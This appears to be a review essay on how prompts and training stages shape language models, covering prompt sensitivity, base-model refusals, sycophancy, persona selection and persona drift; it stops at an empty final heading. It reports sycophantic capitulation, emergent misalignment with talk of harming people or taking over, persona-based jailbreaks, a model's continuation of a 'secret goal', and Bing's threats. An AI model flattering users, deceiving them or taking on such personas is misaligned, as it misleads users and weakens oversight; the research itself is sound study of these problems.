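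How a researcher scores the answers can change the conclusion too. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them on paraphrases of it. Fine-tuning cut the variation in performance by 54 to 71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but had no reliable effect at 8 billion. On a similar task with shopping searches, fine-tuning seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording when Choi scored the answers it wrote freely. The effect disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, although accuracy was similar and over 99.8% of the written answers were valid.

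The split between register and paraphrase is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies varied the two separately on the same task. Layout also differs from register, though both mainly indicate the kind of document. A direct test would put the same questions to a base model and the chat assistant built from it, first in several registers and then in several paraphrases within one register, and report the absolute change in the answers for each.

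Including a worked example makes both kinds of model less sensitive to how a prompt is written, and it appears to help base models more. On multiple-choice questions, one example cut the Llama 2 base model's sensitivity to paraphrase from 0.160 to 0.035, and the chat version's from 0.135 to 0.064. Sensitivity to layout fell from 1.22 to 0.20 in the Mistral base model, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in its chat version. A second and third example added little, as the mixture formula would suggest. *ProSA* (2024) also reports that examples lowered sensitivity in every model tested, even on a science test where they hardly improved accuracy. If a researcher compares a base model given no examples with an assistant, any difference may therefore be due as much to the missing example as to the lack of post-training.

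Chat assistants are still very sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which Llama 2 70B Chat scored 45 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst, where it scored only 9.4%. The paper concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

### Stories that move an assistant's decisions

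Models can also choose differently when a prompt keeps the decision the same but changes the situation around it. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models from 11 families faced two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. One emphasised the risk to the individual and the other emphasised cooperation. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second, although the size of the effect varied a lot between families.

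Some ways of framing a case change an assistant's decisions more than others. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares several framings with plain paraphrase in three assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On its measure of how often decisions shift, paraphrase scored between 18.0 and 21.5%, while retelling the case in value-laden language averaged up to 36.4%. Emphasising a different period of time also had a strong effect. Telling the story more vividly had little more effect than paraphrase, so vivid language alone doesn't seem to account for the shifts.

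For the most detailed experiment, reported in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), Wang, Lester and Srivastava built three investigation games with the same stages and the same four types of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. The assistant investigates a disease outbreak in one game, an IT fault in another, and a theft in a Victorian mansion in the third. They also gave the assistant one of ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "prefers learning through conversation", and ran 1,890 sessions with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B.

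The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Talking made up 29% of actions in the disease game and 6% in the IT game. The disease game had seven characters to talk to and the IT game had five, a difference too small to explain the gap. In the disease game, sessions with more talking were less successful for two of the three models, so the assistants were not simply adapting well to each game.

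Wang and colleagues then checked whether the names of the actions caused the effect. When they replaced "talk", "read" and the others with meaningless codes, GPT-4o's share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%. They also instructed the assistant to use a particular action at least 60% of the time. It generally used that action more, but how much more still depended on the story. Before building a fourth game, set in a kitchen, they predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the first three, because writing about cooking often involves people working together. Talking made up 21% of actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 18% in the first three.

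They attribute this to associations from pretraining, where medical stories involve consultations and IT stories involve manuals. The explanation fits the mixture formula, with a genre of story in place of a kind of document, but they did not examine pretraining data. They also didn't test base models, so the experiment can't show whether post-training weakened the effect. The comparison with personality depends on the personalities being mild, and none of the three assistants is among the newest. Still, a single scenario may strongly affect how cautious or cooperative an assistant appears, so anyone measuring these traits should repeat the test with the same choices in a different story.

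Stories have less effect than role-play on what a model represents as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. These signals hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed much more after conversations in which the model had played a role, which suggests that an assistant's own earlier turns can matter more than text it has clearly labelled as fiction.

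## Do refusing and agreeing with the user begin only with chat training?

Chat assistants turn down harmful requests and often agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model that has only learned to continue text could do either, because people often refuse requests and agree with each other in ordinary writing. Post-training also appears to encourage both, since developers train assistants to decline harmful requests and raters often prefer answers that share their views.

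### Refusals from base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests without chat training, although until 2024 researchers commonly assumed that models learned to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

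In a note added after publication, Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2024) with earlier results that included refusals from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B.

The 48% depends a lot on how the prompts were written. Every prompt presented the request as part of a conversation and ended with a label for the assistant's turn. Qwen's base model handled its chat template well. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers changed the labels until it gave usable replies. The experiment therefore measured what a base model writes when the assistant's turn comes next in the text. Given only the request, a base model might well have continued with a second request, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing prompt.

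The researchers also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose that for every harmful request a refusal had a 30% chance and no other opening had more than 10%. Greedy decoding would produce refusals 100% of the time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce them 30% of the time. Greedy decoding can also understate the refusal rate, if refusals are common but never the most likely reply.

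Identifying refusals by their opening phrases adds another source of error. The method misses a plain "No" and a reply that changes the subject, and it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. Kissane and colleagues expected it to miss more refusals in base models, whose replies are less uniform, so they also read through the outputs as a check. They warn against giving much weight to the exact rates because base models are so sensitive to the prompt. The experiment still shows that post-training doesn't have to create refusal from nothing.

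### Incompetent refusals

LLaMA 1 matters most here because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Some of LLaMA 1's refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, where the stated reason is not understanding the request or not being able to do it. People online often write that they can't help because they don't know how, so LLaMA 1 could have learned these replies from ordinary web pages. It also sometimes just repeated the instruction, so some of its apparent refusals may only be confusion.

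A commenter on the post suspected that the newer base models had received some safety training before release, and suggested testing Pythia. One of the researchers found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels for user and assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt also began with a description of a curious user and an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, even though the description didn't mention safety.

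This result is striking but informal. Many of Pythia's replies were incompetent refusals, and the comment doesn't report how often Pythia refused harmless requests under the same description. If it refused those just as often, the 100% would show only that Pythia had learned to make its assistant apologise a lot.

The base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 seem to use largely the same internal representation of refusal, but the overlap is weaker in LLaMA 1. Post-training may therefore have strengthened an existing behaviour in the two newer models and changed it more deeply in the older one. With only three models, the cause of this difference is unclear.

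Newer base models differ even more in how often they refuse. On 200 harmful requests, *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA and 29.5% for a Ministral. All three refused more often after post-training, though the Qwen model's rate could rise by at most 2.5 points.

Developers can also build safety into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without reflections on safety. Given prompts designed to draw out harmful text, the ordinary base model produced it 9.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the model trained with reflections and 1.0% for a variant of the method. None of these models had undergone supervised fine-tuning. A refusal from a recent base model may therefore come from old web pages, chatbot text or a deliberate decision by the developer, and the refusal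 rate alone doesn't show which.

### The early dispute about sycophancy

Early studies of sycophancy, reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), disagreed about whether base models already show it. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models tended to agree with an opinion the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of their tests, about opinions on language-processing research, with OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning.

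Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they studied were sycophantic. They also found, in a large set of human comparisons between answers, that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. These findings made preference optimisation, which trains a model towards preferred answers, the usual explanation for sycophancy. But Sharma and colleagues began with models that had already been through instruction tuning, so their results leave open how sycophantic the models were before that tuning.

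### A claim before the answer and an objection after it

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from calling two behaviours by one name. They tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions. The user either stated an opinion before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or objected after the model had answered.

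They also separate how much a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer:

lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In an invented example, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong one 20%, while the chat version gives them 95% and 2%. Measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, their leads are 1.1 and 3.9. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the chat version's, although the claim moved both by the same amount. Counting changed answers would make the chat version look less sycophantic when it only started with a larger lead.

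Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20 but barely changed accuracy on most of the question sets. The assistants therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim came before the question, but this doesn't mean the claim pushed them less. The base models also ranked sources much as the assistants did. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion was more persuasive before and after post-training.

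The result was different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models that could be scored mostly kept their correct answers, dropping at most 20% at nearly every level of certainty. The released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they had given with low certainty, and between 6 and 52% of those given with the highest certainty. Yao and colleagues also ran the base models in their chat versions' templates and the assistants in plain text, and concluded that the template neither creates nor removes the behaviour.

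Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the assistant had answered correctly, the assistants switched in 61 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Some base models also switched. The Llama 3.1 base model did so about half the time, however firmly it had held its answer. So base models in this experiment differ from assistants in their resistance to a bare objection, but not to every kind of disagreement.

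Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report something close to the opposite for claims in the prompt, and four of their five model families are the same. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer, wrongly answered examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. Four of the base models switched to the cue's answer only 0.2% to 4% as often as their chat versions. Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its chat version, 5,580 times against about 3,680. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's assistants helped to write and filter its pretraining data, though they couldn't test that.

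Part of the conflict may come from counting the number of switched answers instead of the share of initially correct answers that changed. A base model that did badly in the prompt format would have had few correct answers to lose, so it would appear resistant. The prompts also contained many cues other than a user's opinion. Neither point fully explains a difference this large, and until someone runs both procedures on the same checkpoints, the claim that base models defer to users in the prompt is less secure than Yao and colleagues make it sound.

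De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that post-training can make small models less robust to a false claim but usually makes large ones more robust. Across all the models, endorsing a wrong answer changed 55% of answers when the endorsement came from an expert, 47% when it came from a very confident user and 17% when it came from a very unsure user. Saying only that the user was a professor, or a child, changed fewer than 1%. The models therefore responded to a specific claim, and the speaker's standing strengthened or weakened its effect.

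### Which stage adds agreement?

If sycophancy came mainly from raters preferring agreement, it should rise most during preference optimisation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. The pushback test measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. The opinion test measures how often the model takes the user's side on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third test scores replies to requests for personal advice on whether they validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

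| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
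| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. On advice, the scores were 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base model, and preference optimisation then changed them by at most 4 points. The largest late increase, in Olmo 3's score on opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage meant to reward correctness.

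These figures don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause, though. Other assistants that had been through preference optimisation wrote much of the SFT data for these models. Those assistants could have learned to agree with users, and the new models could have picked up the tendency by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't trace where the tendency came from, because the developers of those assistants don't publish their training data.

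The pushback rows also seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, since the base models score highest. However, the user in this test goes on to give reasons and cite sources, whereas a bare objection offers nothing new. The test also has no neutral follow-up for comparison, so a base model that gets a maths problem right once and wrong the next time counts as giving way, even if the user's argument had no influence on it. SmolLM3 scored 65.9% as a base model, 24.5% after midtraining and 53.4% after SFT, and swings that large suggest that the test measures more than deference.

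Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, include the missing comparison. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, each running from a base model to a finished release. The model reads a short confession, such as one from a narrator who put peanuts in the cookies of a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers then write the assistant's verdict themselves, "wrong" in half of the runs and "acceptable" in the other half, so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. Next the user either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict:

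capitulation = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

The subtraction makes a big difference because, at the end of Olmo 3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

In most of the lines, capitulation was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11. When it first appeared varied widely. In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already showed it at the earliest available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining, although the data included instruction-like text, and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. Instruction data may well have caused the jump in Olmo 3, but other parts of the training mix changed at the same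 time, and similar data didn't produce such a jump during Apertus's pretraining.

Average scores also don't show which stories lead a model to change its verdict when the user disagrees. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Much of the pattern across stories formed during each model's own post-training. A researcher who finds that a base model yields to disagreement on certain questions can't assume that its assistant will yield on the same ones.

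### Is the model writing a character who would refuse or agree?

A common explanation for both behaviours is that a base model refuses or flatters when the character it is writing would. This fits the refusal results reasonably well. A description of a polite assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, and LLaMA 1's blunt replies are about what a stranger on a forum might write. If the explanation is right, a base model should also refuse harmful requests more often when it is writing as a cautious doctor than as a criminal's accomplice, and should answer harmless requests as either character. None of these studies tested that, and without harmless requests even the Pythia result is ambiguous, because the model might have refused those too.

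Sycophancy fits less well. A sensible character would ignore advice from someone who is nearly always wrong, or even take it as a reason to choose something else. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, suggesting an option never made any model less likely to choose it, however unreliable the speaker. For the base models, a claim from a stranger who was nearly always wrong had about the same effect as the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any option. Across all the models, that sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. So a good part of what looks like deference in a base model occurs because a letter becomes more likely once it has appeared in the text.

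The rest depends on who is speaking. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion made the odds of the suggested answer about 2.7 times as high as the mention did, a difference of about one unit of log-odds. The models may be writing as a character who listens to experts, or they may have learned a simpler habit from documents in which experts' claims usually turn out to be correct.

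Base models may score high on opinion tests for another reason. The prompt begins with the user's account of their background and beliefs, then asks which side the model supports. A base model may continue in the user's voice, since one author often writes a whole document, and someone who has just set out their politics usually goes on to express matching views. The score would then be high even though the text contains no flattery. This could account for part of the 71 to 72% that Yang and colleagues found in base models. It is a poor explanation for an assistant's score, because the chat template marks where the user's text ends.

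### Expecting an assistant to depend on the scene in the same way

Researchers who learned on base models can make the reverse mistake. They have seen small changes to the setting make refusals appear or disappear, so when an assistant refuses, they may conclude that something in the prompt suggested an unhelpful speaker. But post-training gives the assistant a consistent way of replying, so its refusal of a harmful request is more likely to reflect what the developer trained it to do. The random-number experiment is consistent with this, since the assistants kept to their usual choices however odd the opening was. However, it didn't test refusals, and none of the work here gives the same harmful requests to a matched base model and assistant in different settings.

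The closest evidence concerns agreement, which still depends on how the conversation is presented. Huang and Cai also presented their conversations as a story about someone talking to an assistant, and every post-trained model they checked capitulated less. In Olmo 3 7B, the story format also changed which verdicts the model abandoned, and results in the two formats were at best weakly correlated. A made-up conversation history can affect an assistant even more. When Gupta and colleagues inserted an earlier assistant reply that committed to a wrong answer, OLMo 2's chat version adopted that answer in about 99% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered correctly.

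Chat assistants also vary so much in how often they refuse that there is no standard rate to compare a base model against. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, a higher rate than some base models showed on a different set of requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found far fewer default refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors, but somewhat more in a newer Qwen model. A user's sense of how often an assistant refuses may therefore be wrong for the next version of the same product.

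## Does a base model have a personality, and how fixed is an assistant's?

Chat users often ask an assistant what it thinks and expect much the same answer the next day. A base model writes as whichever speaker the text implies and has no view of its own. It continues an angry film review with more anger and a fan's letter with praise. Post-training gives an assistant a default persona that usually persists when the subject or tone changes, though some conversations still change it considerably.

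### Whose beliefs are in the text?

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), includes a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model writes the parts of Linda, who expects David to help, David, who has decided not to, and a narrator who knows more than Linda, so it has no single belief about whether David is a good person to ask.

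The same goes for facts. A good base model should put the number of US states at 45 when it continues an almanac from 1900, and at 50 when it continues a recent geography quiz. It has learned both numbers, but it has no speaker of its own who believes one of them is correct.

A base model can play a chatbot if the prompt sets up the part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the usual method. Before the user's message, the software inserts a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue, with a label such as "BOT:" before each of the assistant's lines. The likely continuation is then something such an assistant would say. But a transcript contains both speakers, so after the reply, the likely continuation is the user's label and another user message. The base model will write that too unless the software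 cuts it off. Anyone who reads the whole output as the model's answer will then mistake questions and worries it wrote for the user's character for its own.

### From simulators to role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling models such as GPT-3 simulators, and the characters they produce simulacra. Janus compared the models to the laws of physics, which govern how people with aims behave but have no aims themselves. In the same way, janus argued, it makes sense to ask what a character in GPT-3's text wants, but not what GPT-3 wants.

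janus argued against the idea that GPT-3 wants to play roles or to predict text well, because an agent with that aim should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Pretraining doesn't encourage either behaviour, since it scores each prediction against a document that already exists and never rewards the model for the effects of text it has written. This argument applies to pure prediction, so it is much less reassuring about an assistant trained with reinforcement learning.

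Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea and compared the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who works out the character during the scene. Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it had not settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model similarly starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the text goes on.

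A chatbot's failure to settle on a secret object in the game is weak evidence that its character is unsettled too. It could leave the object open and still refuse the same requests every time, because its training covered which requests to refuse but not which object to choose. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model, although they illustrate the game with ChatGPT. They also point out that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write the object down there, and many current assistants reason in private before they answer.

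The role-play account is more useful for interpreting alarming outputs. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used a version of GPT-4, threatened some users and told others it loved them. On this account, the chats showed that the model can produce threatening and lovesick characters, which is unsurprising after training on novels and screenplays full of them. Many people thought such chats showed the real model, but Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the base model has no "true authentic voice" for a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round an assistant's training) to reveal.

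### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues extend this account to post-training, and they acknowledge that the idea isn't new. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to write for many personas, and post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. To predict what a chat product will do, one should mostly ask what the Assistant would do. In their theory, the Assistant can vary between conversations, and post-training can add skills.

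The selection works like the mixture formula for documents, but with kinds of character instead of documents. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose developers train a model on an answer that slips an unrequested security flaw into a user's program. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Probability after |
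|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 60% | 1% | 7% |
| Sarcastic joker | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Saboteur | 10% | 50% | 58% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column, as it did for documents. A saboteur would behave badly in other ways too, so the model should now give worse answers on subjects unrelated to code. If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters might supply it 90% of the time, and their probabilities would not change.

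Experiments have found both effects. Models trained to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, which is called emergent misalignment. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. These results are the best evidence for the theory, because it predicts them and they would otherwise be very surprising.

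Marks and colleagues also cite odd things that assistants say about themselves. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to the words "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips. Making paperclips is the stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded it. Because the prompt had already stated that a secret goal existed, the output is poor evidence that Claude has such a goal, though it is good evidence about where the model gets its material.

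Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that rose with emergent misalignment. Adding the pattern made the bad behaviour stronger, and removing it made the behaviour weaker. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case they would be overrepresented among the patterns researchers find.

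Some model behaviour doesn't look like that of any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a realistic character and failed, like an actor working from inconsistent stage directions. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because strange behaviour can mostly be explained as a failed portrayal while human-like behaviour is taken as support.

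### Is anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an assistant does, and they compare several views of what else might influence its behaviour.

| View | What could steer behaviour besides the Assistant's character | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing with aims; the model only runs the simulation | Yes |
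| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use | Not always |
| Shoggoth | The underlying model, which may have alien aims | No |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor plays the part faithfully |
| Author or narrative | A story in which the Assistant will later turn bad | No |

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could learn to write as Alice in general and route questions about the Olympics to Bob. Users would get the same false impression either way, but in the second case no character has lied, so a search for dishonesty in the Assistant's character would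 find nothing.

When given the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without its chat template, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the closing lines of a programming notebook file, as a base model might. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the shoggoth view, because they would expect a model with aims of its own to show signs of them in any kind of text.

Another of their tests gave a different result. The researchers wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide its task, with heads meaning a question about dice and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin, the model consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave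 each side about 50%.

The sentence about the coin belongs to the user, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The result is compatible with both the shoggoth view, if the model has taken on the Assistant's preferences, and the operating system view, if the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. But it is evidence against the idea that an assistant is still a pure predictor that has only learned to play one more character. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on the same pair of models, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's base models.

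### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the internal activity of three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a hive mind. Every role had five different instructions and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 replies. Another model judged which replies really took on the role. The researchers then averaged the activity in a middle layer of the network over those replies, which gave them a long list of numbers for each role. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model behaved normally, and subtracted:

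Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the roles

The result is a direction, and researchers can calculate how far the model's activity lies along it at any point in a conversation. A high value means that the activity resembles the default assistant's.

One could define such a direction for any two groups of replies, so it needs a separate check. Lu and colleagues also looked for the largest difference among the roles, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, this difference ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and its direction was close to the Assistant Axis. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble an assistant.

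To see what the direction meant before post-training, the researchers used two matched pairs of base and chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They calculated the axis in each chat model, then steered the base model by adding some of that direction to its activity as it wrote. Since a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, they gave it the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and a model sorted them into categories.

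Steering towards the Assistant led both base models to write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and much less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant persona draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI came later. The completions support this fairly well, since a direction learned entirely in post-training would not be expected to produce therapists in a base model. They don't show that either base model is fundamentally an assistant, because the researchers had to push the model's activity in a direction taken from the chat version, and without that push the speakers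 were more varied. Both models also date from 2024, so their pretraining text may include chatbot answers. Marks and colleagues use these results as part of their evidence, and Jack Lindsey is an author of both papers, so the two don't support each other independently.

### When assistants drift

The same measurement can show when a chat assistant moves away from its default persona, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed near their default persona when helping with coding and writing. They moved far from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about whether AI is conscious, although no user was trying to jailbreak them.

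The assistant's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The position keeps getting lower in these conversations largely because the messages keep getting more intense, so the measurements only partly fit the slow slide that "drift" suggests.

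This also means that an assistant can move back towards its usual personality. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and it gave unethical advice in that role. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's activity returned to its normal range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the samples, though it had complied with the earlier harmful requests every time.

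Models tend to behave more harmfully the further they are from their default persona, but the relationship is only moderate. Across 2,750 openings in which Qwen played a role, its distance from that persona correlated with how often it then answered harmful questions. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in the three models, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Roles at similar distances can differ in how harmful they are. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon is likely to help with ransomware.

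Lu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the persona affects behaviour by holding it in place. Whenever activity along the axis fell below a set minimum, they raised it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings by its results on these tests, so the gain on new prompts may be smaller.

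The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its persona. This may be less true of current products, because the three models they tested were mid-sized and ran without step-by-step reasoning, and other models played the users. But deployed assistants have changed character too. In its introduction to related work on persona vectors, Anthropic mentions xAI's Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

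### Can an assistant still write as somebody else?

If post-training selects one character, it might also make a model worse at writing as other characters. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) describes an early test of this on three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 line. The prompts asked for a story by an author of a particular education, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and also varied the audience and the kind of story. Each model wrote one story for every combination, making 1,458 stories per model and 4,374 in all.

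A program then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fell into no clear group. Those from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the free version of ChatGPT at the time, formed many groups, such as one about a man named Kofi, a tree and a village. Names such as Amara and Rachel recurred whichever author the prompt specified. Hamilton concluded that this model hardly adjusted its stories to the author.

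The study is now mainly of historical interest. All three models had been post-trained, so it offers no comparison with a base model. Shared vocabulary is also a rough measure of authorship, since one author can write about many villages. Hamilton suspects the amount of preference training was the cause, but gpt-3.5-turbo differed from the older models in other ways too. Even so, a user who asks an assistant to write as a farmer from Ghana may get the assistant's usual idea of one.

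### Twenty self-descriptions

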